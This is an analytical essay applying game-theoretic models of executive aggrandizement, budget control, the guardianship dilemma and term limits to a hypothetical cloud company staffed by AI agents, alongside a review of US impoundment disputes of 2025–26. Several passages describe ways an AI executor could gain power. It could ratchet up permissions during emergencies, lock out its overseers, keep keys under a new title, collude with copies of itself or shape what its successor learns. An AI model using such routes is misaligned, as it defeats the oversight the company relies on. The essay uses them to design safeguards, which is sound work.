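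Week 1 is calm. If the adjudicator refuses a claim, it scores 0 this week, but the executor stays at 0.3 permanently. An outage then scores $-(0.3 - 3.3)^2 = -9$, a break-in also scores $-9$, and the average future week scores $-0.90$, so the total for refusing is $-0.90$.

If the adjudicator grants a claim of 0.47, it scores $-(0.47 - 0.3)^2$, or about $-0.03$, this week. Its future is worth $-0.87$ instead of $-0.90$, because it can still hand over full authority in the next outage. The total is again $-0.90$, so the adjudicator is indifferent. The paper assumes that an indifferent court upholds the claim, so 0.47 is the most the executor can get.

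| Week | Conditions | Authority before | Total if it refuses | Largest claim it accepts | Total if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | 0.30 | −0.90 | 0.47 | −0.90 |
| 2 | Calm | 0.47 | −0.96 | 0.53 | −0.96 |
| 3 | Outage | 0.53 | −8.63 | 1.00 | −6.68 |

In week 3, full authority scores $-5.29$ during the outage and $-1.39$ afterwards, which is still much better than facing the outage with authority of 0.53. From week 4 the executor may change anything without review, even in calm weeks, although the adjudicator's ideal is still 0.3. If each week has a 5 percent chance of an outage, the executor has about a 93 percent chance of reaching this point within a year.

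The same example illustrates two other results of the paper. A break-in week would not stop the executor's authority from growing, because the adjudicator would still let it go from 0.30 to 0.31. And an executor that started week 1 with no authority could claim 0.63, overtaking the one that started with 0.30 and got 0.47. Freezing an executor at 0 would do so much harm that the adjudicator tolerates a much bigger jump. Howell and colleagues call this a "reversal of fortunes". It suggests that starting an executor with very few permissions may not limit its authority for long if the first refusal is final.

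### The assumptions that carry the result

The result depends mainly on the assumption that nobody can withdraw authority once the court has granted it. The adjudicator's ruling was right for week 3, but it does damage from week 4, when the adjudicator would prefer to go back to 0.3 and can't. Howell and colleagues defend the assumption as a fair description of American courts, which hardly ever take back a presidential power they have approved. They also concede that if a court could always reverse itself, complete and permanent authority would be impossible by assumption.

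The model applies to agents where something makes it impractical to revoke a permission, which is normally routine in software. The executor may have built a service that customers now rely on and that only works with the wider permission, or revocation may itself need the executor's keys. A language model acting as adjudicator could also create the problem on its own if it reads its past rulings before each decision and treats them as binding.

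The paper also assumes that emergencies can be extreme. The largest possible shock must exceed $1/(1-\beta)$, which guarantees that the worst emergency justifies giving up control permanently. With $\beta = 0.5$ the threshold is 2, and the outages in the example are at 3. With $\beta = 0.99$ the threshold would be 100, an emergency in which the adjudicator's ideal lies about a hundred times beyond the whole range of authority. It is hard to picture a company's servers, or most governments, facing an emergency that large.

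Milder outages don't entirely remove the problem. If outages were at $\theta = 1$ instead of 3, the adjudicator would refuse full authority to any executor that already held more than 0.6. In a note on such cases, Howell and colleagues argue that the executive still ends up with at least 0.6. It may get more, since it can deliberately stay below that threshold and wait for a severe enough emergency.

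The adjudicator's impatience also matters. An average week scores $-0.90$ if the executor's authority stays at 0.3 for ever and $-1.39$ if it stays at the full level. A company that cares about next year as much as this week would prefer the first, so in this example it would do better with an adjudicator that refused every claim than with one that weighed each claim on its merits. This is an inference from invented numbers, but it supports an accumulation cap that the company sets and the adjudicator can't raise. In the model, the executor would reach a cap of 0.5, and the average week would then score $-0.94$.

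Finally, the model assumes that the politician always wants more power. Howell and colleagues say that self-restraint by politicians could prevent absolutism, but they don't expect much of it from American presidents. Whether an executor agent would also want more power is an open question.

### What the extensions change

A final refusal seems artificial, so Howell and colleagues also try a milder one. If the court rejects a claim of 0.7, the politician can't claim 0.7 or more again but can still claim 0.6. The court still accepts some new claim in every period, and the politician still reaches complete authority if impatient enough or patient enough. For levels of patience in between, they can't rule out that the politician would deliberately provoke a refusal and settle for less. They also let the court decide how far authority grows. Growth then pauses in bad periods but continues in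 good ones, so the politician's power to make claims speeds up the growth of authority but doesn't cause it.

In the online appendix to the journal version, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2022) allow the court to reopen all its precedents with probability $\lambda$ each period. This is mathematically equivalent to making the court less patient, with $\beta(1-\lambda)$ in place of $\beta$, and the court still accepts new claims. With a one-in-five chance each week, the adjudicator in the example would still accept 0.47 in week 1. But if a chance came in a calm week, it would cut the executor back to about 0.26, slightly below its ideal, because it anticipates further claims. Authority would then rise and fall instead of only rising. In the journal version's abstract, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) also qualify their claim, describing the accumulation of authority as "often persistent" where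 the working paper's abstract had "persistent".

Frequent turnover of politicians limits authority less than one might hope. In this extension, two rivals alternate in office, and each loses as much from the other's authority as they gain from their own. A politician who expects to lose office soon might deliberately claim too much authority, so that the court refuses and its refusal binds the successor. Howell and colleagues show that this can happen in equilibrium only if the chance of staying in office is below a threshold that is itself less than one half. In a further version where one side usually wins, the weaker side provokes refusals if it cares enough about the future and its rival is dominant enough.

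Monthly role rotation would satisfy the condition on turnover, because an executor would be almost certain to leave. It wouldn't satisfy the condition on rivalry if the next executor is a copy of the same model with the same instructions, because the outgoing executor then has no reason to constrain its successor. If the adjudicator rotates, it becomes stricter before leaving when it expects a more permissive successor, and more lenient when it expects a stricter one.

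The paper also finds that courts concede more when conditions are more volatile, because an executive that cannot act is then a bigger risk. An executor that caused some of its own outages would benefit from this, but the model excludes that possibility by treating shocks as random.

### If permissions expire

The result depends on an assumption that fails when permissions expire. Howell and colleagues mostly leave expiry aside in the working paper, so what follows is inference from their payoff function. If every permission lapses on Sunday night and the adjudicator makes a new ruling on Monday, no ruling affects later weeks, so the adjudicator compares only the scores for the week ahead.

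The outcome depends on what the executor has if the adjudicator refuses. If permissions lapse to zero, the executor can claim 0.6 in every calm week, because 0.6 and zero are equally far from the ideal of 0.3. If they lapse to a standing permission of 0.3, the executor gets nothing extra in calm weeks, but it keeps 0.3 during a break-in, when it should have none. Both versions average about $-0.71$ a week, well above the $-1.39$ under permanent full authority. An adjudicator that could grant part of a request, or cut the standing permission, would average $-0.63$.

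So expiry helps a good deal in the example, and it helps more if the adjudicator can amend requests as well as accept or refuse them. The calculation assumes that the adjudicator observes outages directly instead of relying on the executor's reports as the rule-maker did when it renewed the emergency override.

Howell and colleagues discuss authority that applies only in certain conditions. Their example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in a crisis, usually for six months, with power to suspend ordinary rights. The arrangement worked for centuries, until Sulla abused it and Caesar had himself named dictator for life. Howell and colleagues conjecture that if precedents applied separately to each category of conditions, the executive would gradually acquire as much authority as possible within each category. An emergency permission might then grow from one emergency to the next,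 even if it never applied at other times.

### Asking first or acting first

In these models, claims to authority go before a court, but an executor can also use a power and see whether anybody objects. *The Politician's Province* (Howell and Wolton 2018) compares the two approaches. A politician who asks first has to spend time bargaining but gets broad, secure authority. One who acts first avoids the bargaining but risks reversal in court. If the action survives, it sets a precedent that protects only the same action in future.

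Their main result concerns elections. A politician whose policies are popular may ask for broad authority because the rival would inherit it too, which gives voters a reason to keep the rival out. This has no counterpart where nobody votes. The payoffs are still useful without the elections. Say an action is worth $\lambda$ to the executor, asking costs $c$, and acting without permission leads to a reversal with probability $q$ and a penalty $k$. Over a single period, asking gives $\lambda - c$ and acting gives $(1-q)\lambda - qk$, so the executor does better to ask first only if

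$$c < q(\lambda + k).$$

If the value is 100, the penalty is 100 and the chance of reversal is 10 percent, the executor will ask for approval only if asking lowers its payoff by less than 20. A company that wants its executor to ask can make approvals faster or catch more unapproved actions. If approvals are slow and checks are rare, even a fairly large penalty won't be enough to make it ask.

Grillo and colleagues restate the models in a common framework that applies the same arithmetic to the restrainer. Opposing the executive costs the restrainer $c$ and works with probability $q$, so opposition is worthwhile only when $q$ times the harm it would prevent exceeds $c$. If an adjudicator spends 10 credits on reviewing a claim and its rulings take effect half the time, it should ignore any claim about less than 20 credits of harm. An executor could then take many steps that each do 19 credits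 of harm without meeting resistance, which is a simple explanation of why slow aggrandizement works.

In Miller's (2021) model, the restrainer takes over if the incumbent falls, so it has a reason to raise false alarms, which makes its true alarms less believable. Rotating the three roles among the same three agents could create the same incentive by making the adjudicator next in line to control the tools and resources.

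Few studies have tested such models empirically. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, ten deal with restraint by other elites, and only three of those are about aggrandizement alone. The ten papers either cite none of these models or cite ones in which voters do the restraining. *Executive Absolutism* is therefore best treated as a precise account of how a ratchet could work, but there is little evidence yet on how often one does.

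### Splitting control of the budget

Purse control gives another role a say over money as well as permissions. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) examine when dividing power over the budget protects voters from officials who divert public money to themselves. The voters in their model can't write a detailed contract and can only re-elect or dismiss officials. Dividing power helps these voters if the two bodies that share it have opposed interests over the budget and neither can spend without the other's agreement. If agreement isn't required, voters are worse off than if power had not been divided.

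A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A single official controls the company's $B = 10{,}000$ credits a week and values each week $\delta = 0.9$ times as much as the one before. The company tolerates some waste $r$ each week and dismisses the official for anything more. The official can take everything once and lose the post, or take $r$ every week, which is worth $r/(1-\delta)$ in total. Staying within the limit is worthwhile only if

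$$\frac{r}{1-\delta} \ge B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \ge (1-\delta)B = 1{,}000.$$

If the company tolerates less than 1,000, the official prefers to take everything, so the company has to let a tenth of its budget go to waste.

If two officials have separate keys to the same account and each takes $r$ a week, either could instead grab the remaining $B - r$ at once. Each therefore needs $r/(1-\delta) \ge B - r$, so $r$ must be at least 909 credits a week. The total waste rises to 1,818 because the company has to make it worthwhile for both officials not to empty the account.

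The arrangement that works splits the decision between two officials. One proposes the total that the two may keep for themselves, the other proposes how to divide it, and both must approve. If they disagree, each gets a fixed 100 credits. The divider therefore offers the other official only 100, the amount that official would get by refusing. The official who sets the total gets 100 whether the total is 200 or 10,000, but loses the post if it is too high, and so keeps it at 200. This reduces waste from 1,000 credits to 200.

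A side deal undoes this. If the two agree to take everything and split it, each gets 5,000 at once, compared with a total of 1,000 from staying in office at 100 a week. Two agents that run on the same model and earn the same reward may need no explicit deal, because their interests were never opposed. For purse control to work as it does in this model, the company would have to give the agents different aims, perhaps by rewarding the rule-maker for unspent credits and the executor for completed work. Too strong a reward for saving would leave the servers underfunded, so the company would have to set it carefully.

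Rotation weakens the incentive to behave well in this model, because that incentive comes from future weeks in office and rotation removes some of them. If the single official faced a one-in-four chance of replacement each week regardless of conduct, $\delta$ would effectively fall from 0.9 to 0.675, and the waste the company must tolerate would rise to 3,250 credits. If the end date were fixed and known, nothing in the model would deter the official from taking all 10,000 credits in the last week. The threat of dismissal never deters an agent that places no value on keeping its role, so the company has to limit such an agent by technical means.

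### The guardianship dilemma

Some of an executor's powers are more like force than money. An executor that can revoke any credential to shut out an intruder can also revoke the adjudicator's credentials. Political scientists call the same problem in armies the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect the state can also seize it.

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, model a government that chooses the size and pay of an army that could overthrow it. The government can pay soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive, or it can keep the army smaller than defence alone would require. In a simplified version, if a coup succeeds with probability $p$, success is worth $V$ and failure brings nothing, soldiers stay loyal when their pay is at least $pV$. If $V$ is 100 and a bigger army raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the minimum pay that keeps them loyal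 rises from 20 to 60.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning forgets the enemy. An army that overthrows the government must then face the outside threat itself, after a struggle that has weakened it. Take an army with pay of 50, a 60 percent chance of a successful coup and a prize of 100, and suppose that pay and prize are both worthless if the enemy wins. Against a mild threat, the country survives with probability 0.95 if the army is loyal and 0.90 after a coup, so loyalty is worth 47.5 and a coup 54. Against a severe threat the chances might be 0.70 and 0.40, and then loyalty is worth 35 and a coup only 24. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

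On this argument, a serious threat makes the army more loyal, so a ruler can safely build a strong one to meet it. The danger arises when the ruler is uncertain how serious the threat is, and it comes more from the generals' private knowledge than from their strength. A ruler who believes the threat is severe will think paying the generals 50 is enough, while generals who know it is mild will see that they would gain more from a coup.

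McMahon and Slantchev's reason for loyalty does not apply well to the cloud example. A coup weakens an army because the army has to fight people who would otherwise have fought beside it. The cloud executor never needed the rule-maker or the adjudicator to keep the servers running, so it could handle outages about as well after locking them out. The two survival probabilities would be nearly equal, and the older version of the dilemma would return. Paying the executor to stay loyal may not work either, since it isn't clear what a company could offer an agent that the agent would value. That leaves Besley and Robinson's other option, a weaker force. For example, the executor could have the power to suspend outside accounts but not those of the other two roles, even if this sometimes slows its response to an attack.

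### Why an optimal executor would keep its options open

All these models assume that the executive wants power or money, but the theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., conference version 2021) does not. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward over time. A state's power is roughly what an optimal agent starting there would earn on average across many possible reward functions.

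Suppose the cloud executor can either delete a spare administrator key, which leaves one possible final arrangement of the servers, or keep it, which leaves three others. Each possible goal gives each of the four arrangements a reward drawn at random from the same distribution. The arrangement with the highest reward has a 3/4 chance of being one of the three that require the key, so keeping the key is optimal for three-quarters of the goals, even though none of them rewards keeping the key itself. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 0.5 with the key deleted and 0.75 with it kept.

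The theorem is more general than this example because it doesn't need independent draws. It applies to any reward function and covers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the options on one side include a matching copy of all the options on the other, the larger side is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements. For agents that care enough about the distant future, the comparison depends on the number of situations they could end up in permanently. Shutdown usually leads to only one, so avoiding it is optimal for most rearrangements.

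This gives the executor the same reason for claiming authority that the court in *Executive Absolutism* has for granting it. Each gains from keeping options open for a future it can't predict. Because both favor broader authority, a company shouldn't expect disagreement between them to limit permissions.

The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, while a trained language model is not optimal and sees only part of the system it works in. The theorem also requires the larger set of options to contain a counterpart of the smaller set, and a real environment may not have that symmetry.

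The theorem's most important limit is that "most" goals means most rearrangements of the rewards, and a company doesn't choose its executor's reward at random. If the executor is rewarded for handing back keys it no longer needs, handing them back can be optimal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that reward function belongs to the minority. Predicting how a particular executor will behave therefore requires evidence about what its training actually rewarded, which the theorem doesn't provide.

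## How well budget control and term limits have restrained governments

On paper, the US Constitution meets Persson, Roland and Tabellini's condition that neither side can spend without the other's agreement, since the president may not spend money that Congress hasn't granted. It is less clear on whether the president may refuse to spend money that Congress has granted, which was the issue in most American budget disputes of 2025 and 2026. Term limits have a similar gap, since quite a few presidents have changed them, though hardly any have openly ignored them.

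### How purse control works in law

The US Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that grants up to a set amount of money for a set purpose and period. If Congress gives an agency $50 million for flood defences in fiscal year 2026, the agency can't build a road with it, promise contractors $51 million, or sign new contracts with it after 30 September 2026, when the fiscal year ends.

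The U.S. Constitution itself bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. The money runs out if Congress does nothing, so each newly elected House has to decide again whether to pay the soldiers.

In *The Federalist 58* (1788), Madison called the power over the purse the "most complete and effectual weapon" a constitution could give the people's representatives. His evidence came from Britain, where the House of Commons had started out weak and used money bills to take power from the Crown. He also asked who would give in first if the House withheld money and the government began to seize up. He expected it to be the smaller body with the more permanent and conspicuous posts, because its members have more to lose when the government stops working. (His immediate concern was a quarrel between the House and the Senate, but the argument applies even better to a president,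 who is one person.)

The fight over the border barriers partly supports Madison's reasoning. Parts of the government closed for 35 days in the winter of 2018–19, and President Trump reopened them without getting the money he wanted. Three weeks later he declared a national emergency and found the money elsewhere. Madison's reasoning predicts which side gives in, but it assumes that side has no other source of money.

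The Antideficiency Act of 1870 bars officials from spending or committing money beyond what Congress has granted, or before Congress grants it. Offenders can in theory go to prison for two years, though there is no known prosecution. The Act also requires the executive to release most appropriations in instalments, so that agencies don't spend a year's money early and ask for more. The White House budget office (OMB) controls the instalments, so the president's staff control when nearly every agency receives its money.

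The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. Congress passed it after President Richard Nixon refused to spend money on programmes he disliked, including more than half of an $11 billion grant for sewage treatment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains the procedure in its guide *Impoundment Control Act*. The president may delay spending within the fiscal year for a few practical reasons, such as savings from greater efficiency. He may also ask Congress to cancel an appropriation, for any reason, and withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while it decides. Unless Congress passes a law cancelling the money in that time, he has to release it. If he doesn't, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can sue.

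The procedure has worked as intended, with Congress deciding the outcome both when it refused a request and when it granted one. In May 2018 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $15 billion, the Senate narrowly refused, and the money became available again that summer. In June 2025 he asked Congress to cancel about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid, and it agreed.

### Who runs the payment system

Congress grants the money, but the executive's employees keep the accounts, sign the contracts and send the payments, so an executive can redirect money. The administration took $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects to pay for the border barriers. In October 2025, when appropriations had lapsed and Congress had approved no pay for the armed forces, the administration paid them from about $8 billion in unspent research money. Few members of Congress complained, because few wanted soldiers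 to go unpaid, even though the two-year clause was meant to keep soldiers' pay under congressional control.

An executive may also find money that never passed through the legislature. After Congress cut off funding for Nicaragua's Contra rebels in 1984, President Ronald Reagan's staff raised money from foreign governments and secretly added profits from selling arms to Iran.

Delaying spending is less visible than refusing to spend. In the summer of 2019, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used its power to release agency funds in instalments to withhold $214 million in military aid for Ukraine. The Government Accountability Office ruled in January 2020 that this broke the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, but OMB had released the money four months earlier.

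The dispute reached the Treasury's payment systems in early 2025, when staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, gained access to them. The systems pay out more than $5 trillion a year. The senior civil servant who oversaw them resisted, then left. Nineteen states sued, and a federal judge blocked the access on 8 February. A second judge extended the ban two weeks later, then relaxed it in April and May after the Treasury described how it would vet and train the staff. Her rulings dealt with careless handling of sensitive data and left the executive in charge of the systems, as it has always been. Also in February, the federal disaster agency withdrew $80 million from New York City's bank account, a week after paying it to the city for sheltering migrants.

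A rule-maker that grants credits while the executor keeps the ledger is in the same position as Congress. It can see what it granted, but it depends on the executor to spend the credits and record the spending.

### Money withheld in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found six times that the Trump administration had violated the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, including in a case about emergency shelter money (Hoptown Chronicle, *Watchdog agency says Trump violated law for sixth time*). Other cases concerned electric-vehicle chargers, preschools, libraries and medical research. In the medical research case, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had cancelled more than 1,800 grants. A new administration may take time to review grants against its priorities, but GAO said that NIH had gone further and eliminated the spending altogether (The Washington Times,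 2025). In August 2025 the Supreme Court nevertheless voted five to four to let about $783 million in cancellations stand for the time being, largely because it thought claims about grants belonged in a different court.

The record of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) doesn't fit very well with the description "hyper partisan", which Russell Vought, who runs the Office of Management and Budget, has given it. Of the ten most recent decisions on GAO's list, which ends in 2025, four found a violation, four found none and two were mixed. In 2014 it also ruled against President Barack Obama's administration, which spent nearly $1 million moving five Guantánamo prisoners without giving Congress the required notice. Vought's side can cite GAO's 2021 decision clearing President Biden's pause on building the border barriers. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, says the Trump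 administration has obstructed GAO's inquiries, which would make violations harder to establish.

The largest open challenge to the Act uses the Act's own procedure. On 28 August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid and withheld the money while Congress considered the request. The Act allows 45 days for this, but the fiscal year ended after 33 days and the money expired. This was the first such "pocket rescission" in nearly 50 years, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. Normally the money is spent if Congress does nothing, but when the request is made this late in the fiscal year, the money expires instead.

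Aid organisations sued, and the Supreme Court let the administration withhold the money. According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the Court said in a short order that the government had "made a sufficient showing" that the 1974 Act barred the lawsuit, but that this wasn't a final decision on the merits. The Court also gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs.

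The second pocket rescission targeted domestic spending. On 25 September 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the November elections, Trump moved to cancel $810 million from 11 accounts. Of this, $567 million came from programmes serving refugees and other non-citizens, according to NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026). The White House argues that the Act permits pocket rescissions because it does not expressly forbid them. GAO replied four days later that the Act requires the president to release the money, whatever the amount, unless Congress passes a law cancelling it. California and six other states sued within days, according to Berg's *States Sue Trump Over 'Theft' Of $810M Congressional Funds* (2026).

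The two pocket rescissions total about $5.7 billion, while Congress provides roughly $1.8 trillion a year through annual appropriations. Congress therefore still controls most of this spending, even before a final court ruling. But the amounts so far are a poor guide to how much a president could cancel, because the method could be used on any appropriation that expires on 30 September.

If the 1974 Act does bar lawsuits by the money's intended recipients, enforcement now depends on the comptroller general, and GAO has never won a judgment under the Act. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that suing was a "last resort". The last comptroller general's 15-year term ended in December 2025. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* explains that Congress recommends candidates, but the president makes the nomination and the Senate confirms it. Trump has since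 nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, the office that has been withholding the money. Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?* relays a Politico report from after the November 2026 elections that GAO still hadn't gone to court and several Republican senators had doubts about the choice. An executive that picks its own auditor is doing what Chávez did with Venezuela's tribunal, though here the Senate can still refuse.

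GAO also tends to issue its findings late. On 7 October 2026 it concluded that the health department had illegally withheld $78 million for healthcare research in the previous year, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*. By then the agency that should have awarded the grants had lost most of its staff, so even a court order to spend the money might not have restored the programme quickly.

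Taking an agency out of the yearly budget doesn't necessarily protect it. Congress tried to keep the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks and lenders, independent of yearly budget fights by requiring the central bank, the Federal Reserve, to transfer whatever the bureau's director decides is reasonably necessary. But the director has to request the money, and in November 2025 Vought, who was also the bureau's acting director, declined to. The Federal Reserve was paying out more in interest than it earned, and government lawyers argued that it therefore had no "combined earnings" to transfer. Three federal district courts have rejected that reading, in December 2025, March 2026 and September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. The third also held that refusing to request the money violated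 the separation of powers, the first ruling in the dispute on constitutional grounds, as Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) notes.

The cloud company could run into both problems. An executor that prefers website work to backups can hold the week's 3,000 backup credits until they lapse on Sunday night. Expiry protects the rule-maker against overspending, but it makes deliberate underspending easier. A bill in Congress would make OMB release funds at least 90 days before they expire, and the company could likewise require the executor to commit the backup credits by Thursday. If the company funds the adjudicator separately, it should make the payment on schedule without requiring anyone to request it.

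### How often leaders evade term limits

Term limits are easier to study than budgets because there are more countries to compare and it's usually clear whether a president left on time. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) looked at every country that had presidential term limits at any point after 2000. They found 234 cases in 106 countries where a president's final term was due to end by August 2018. Presidents tried to get around the limit in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 40.

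| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the leader can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |
| All methods | 60 | 40 |

Leaders tried to get around term limits on 60 of 234 occasions, or about a quarter. Versteeg and colleagues put the share at one-third because they exclude presidents who didn't reach the end of their term, and at about half if they also exclude the strongest democracies. Counting all 234 occasions, leaders succeeded 17 percent of the time. Term limits have a better record than the famous cases suggest, but much of that record comes from countries where few presidents try to evade them.

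None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because term limits are so clear. A government can violate free speech and deny it, but anyone can see when a leader has stayed past two terms. Even China's government, which routinely violates the constitution's free-speech clause, amended the constitution so that Xi Jinping could stay past 2023. Because a clear rule is hard to break openly, leaders who want to stay try to change it, so how well it restrains them depends on who can change it.

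Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court in the study to stop an attempt to evade term limits. It blocked President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010, after he had amended the constitution to get his second. Courts had a part in 30 percent of the successful evasions. Most of the attempts that failed did so after popular resistance, including in Burkina Faso and Paraguay, where protesters set fire to parliament.

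These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that protest works and courts don't. When a proposal never became formal, Versteeg and colleagues relied partly on social unrest to decide whether it counted as an attempt. A president who floated the idea and dropped it after colleagues quietly objected would probably not appear in the data. They say only a few cases were this unclear, but a few could matter when there were only 20 failures. Protest can also fail, as it did in Burundi in 2015, when security forces killed dozens of people demonstrating against President Pierre Nkurunziza's third term and he stayed in office.

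The success rates by method have the same problem. New constitutions worked five times out of five, but a president who can get a country to adopt one is already powerful and might have succeeded another way. Presidents who expect to lose often don't try. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but knew it would never work, and the study doesn't count him. Two-thirds is therefore the success rate among leaders who thought they had a good chance, and it doesn't show how likely a randomly chosen president would be to succeed.

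In *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a newer report for the democracy group Freedom House, Grothe and Vaughan (2026) find at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules on tenure or benefited from a change. The count covers only leaders still in office, some of whom took power decades ago, so it can't show how often such attempts are made or succeed. More than 85 percent of these leaders govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. In 2025 alone, Grothe and Vaughan list moves to extend tenure in six countries, including El Salvador, where a legislature packed with President Nayib Bukele's supporters abolished term limits. They also describe failed attempts, such as President Macky Sall's delay of Senegal's February 2024 election, which the Constitutional Council blocked. That case suggests that courts can restrain leaders a little more than the earlier study found.

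The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) reports that African leaders increasingly respected term limits between 2000 and 2015, but that the trend then reversed. By 2024, leaders in 14 African countries had stayed in power for more than two terms after evading a limit.

Several leaders obeyed term limits but kept power by moving to another post. Vladimir Putin became Russia's prime minister in 2008, after serving the two consecutive presidential terms he was allowed, and returned as president in 2012. In 2024 Togo's parliament moved executive power from the presidency to a new post with no term limit, which President Faure Gnassingbé then took. An executor could do the same if the company rotated the title but not the access, for instance by becoming the "maintenance agent" and keeping the old deployment keys. The rotation rule should therefore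 apply to whoever holds the keys. It should also cover agents that the outgoing executor started or configured, because a controllable successor is much easier to arrange in software than it was for the six presidents who tried it.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue for a milder limit that lets presidents run again after a term out of office. Presidents who want to stay are more likely to leave under such a limit, and the break gives rival politicians time to build support. This would suit the cloud company, which might want last month's executor back in the spring. But the break helps only if someone else gains strength during it, and an identical copy filling in for a month would not.

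### Hamilton's case against forced rotation

The original US Constitution had no presidential term limit. In *The Federalist 72* (1788), Hamilton defended this omission and listed five harms a ban on re-election would do. It would weaken the president's reasons for behaving well and tempt a bad president to steal or seize power. The country would lose experienced presidents, it might lose a president it particularly needed during a war, and policy would change abruptly with each new president.

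Hamilton's second point is the most relevant here. He wrote that a greedy president who knows when his income will stop would try to make the harvest "as abundant as it was transitory". If the same man could hope for re-election, he might restrain himself for fear of losing it. The official in the earlier budget example, who knows which week is the last, has the same incentive to take as much as possible before leaving. Hamilton added that an ambitious president, facing permanent exclusion at the height of his power, would be more tempted to keep it by force. In Versteeg and colleagues' study, a third of the leaders who reached their term limit tried to stay in power, mostly through constitutional amendments rather than force.

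There is good evidence that officials steal more in their last term. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan used audits of Brazilian municipalities that the federal government had picked by lottery. Mayors in their first term, who could run again, diverted 27 percent less money than mayors in their second and last consecutive term. Because of the lottery, the audits didn't target places already suspected of theft, which is a large advantage over most corruption data. But mayors weren't randomly assigned to terms. Second-term mayors have won twice and had longer to learn how to steal, and Ferraz and Finan had to adjust for differences like these. The study also measured only what officials do while a limit is in force, not how much more they would take if they could stay for twenty years.

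Rotation therefore needs a separate safeguard for the last days of a term. The cloud company could freeze large transfers in the final week, or let the next executor inspect the accounts before the current one's term ends. Hamilton's worry about lost experience is probably less serious for software, since a new agent can start with its predecessor's notes. But if the predecessor writes those notes, it decides what the next executor learns about the servers.

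### Whether law or politics restrains the executive

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that separation of powers no longer does much to constrain the president. In their account, legislators hand over broad powers because a modern state has to react quickly to crises and manage complicated programmes. Judges defer to the executive because they know less and review its decisions late. Posner and Vermeule also think the statutes Congress passed in the 1970s to control the president's war and emergency powers have mostly failed.

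Posner and Vermeule argue that politics is what restrains presidents, who need to win elections, keep public support and be believed. A president whom nobody trusts gets less done, so a sensible one gives up some freedom to earn trust, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent investigator look into a scandal. Posner and Vermeule also think Americans fear dictatorship more than the evidence warrants.

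Prakash and Ramsey reply in *The Goldilocks Executive* (2012) that the book overlooks how much presidents still need Congress for money and new laws, and how regularly they obey courts. Pildes, in *Law and the President* (2012), and Huq, in *Binding the Executive* (2012), question the division between law and politics. Breaking the law can lose a president support, and legal rules give opponents something definite to rally around. The Colombian ruling against Uribe may have worked this way, because it could stop him only if he and everyone else accepted it.

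The historical record is hard to use against either side. In 1973 Congress voted to cut off money for bombing Cambodia. Nixon vetoed the first bill, then accepted a ban from 15 August, and the bombing stopped on that day. Congress's control of spending appears to have clearly worked, but this happened during the Watergate scandal, and a more popular president might have kept resisting Congress and won. Obama promised in January 2009 to close the Guantánamo prison within a year. Congress barred spending on moving its prisoners to the United States, and 41 of them were still there when he left office eight years later. He generally kept to the ban even though he thought it was wrong, which favours Prakash and Ramsey. But the ban was also popular, so Posner and Vermeule could claim the case.

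Separating the effect of legal limits from that of political strength would require several cases in which a president was politically strong but legally barred from withholding money, or politically weak but legally free to withhold it, with little else different. There are few such cases. The historical record also omits times when a president considered withholding money but never proposed it, expecting to lose in court or in the polls. Decisions by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are a good record of what the executive did with particular sums, and they can establish that it broke a statute, but they can't show how much it would have withheld without the statute.

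The laws of the 1970s do seem to have had some effect. For more than 40 years after 1974, presidents mostly worked within the impoundment procedure, and it still decided the outcome in 2018. By 2025, the president was more willing to test it, and the majority in Congress did less to stop him. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, condemned the 2026 cancellation, but Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* reports that a ban on pocket rescissions did not make it into Congress's latest funding package.

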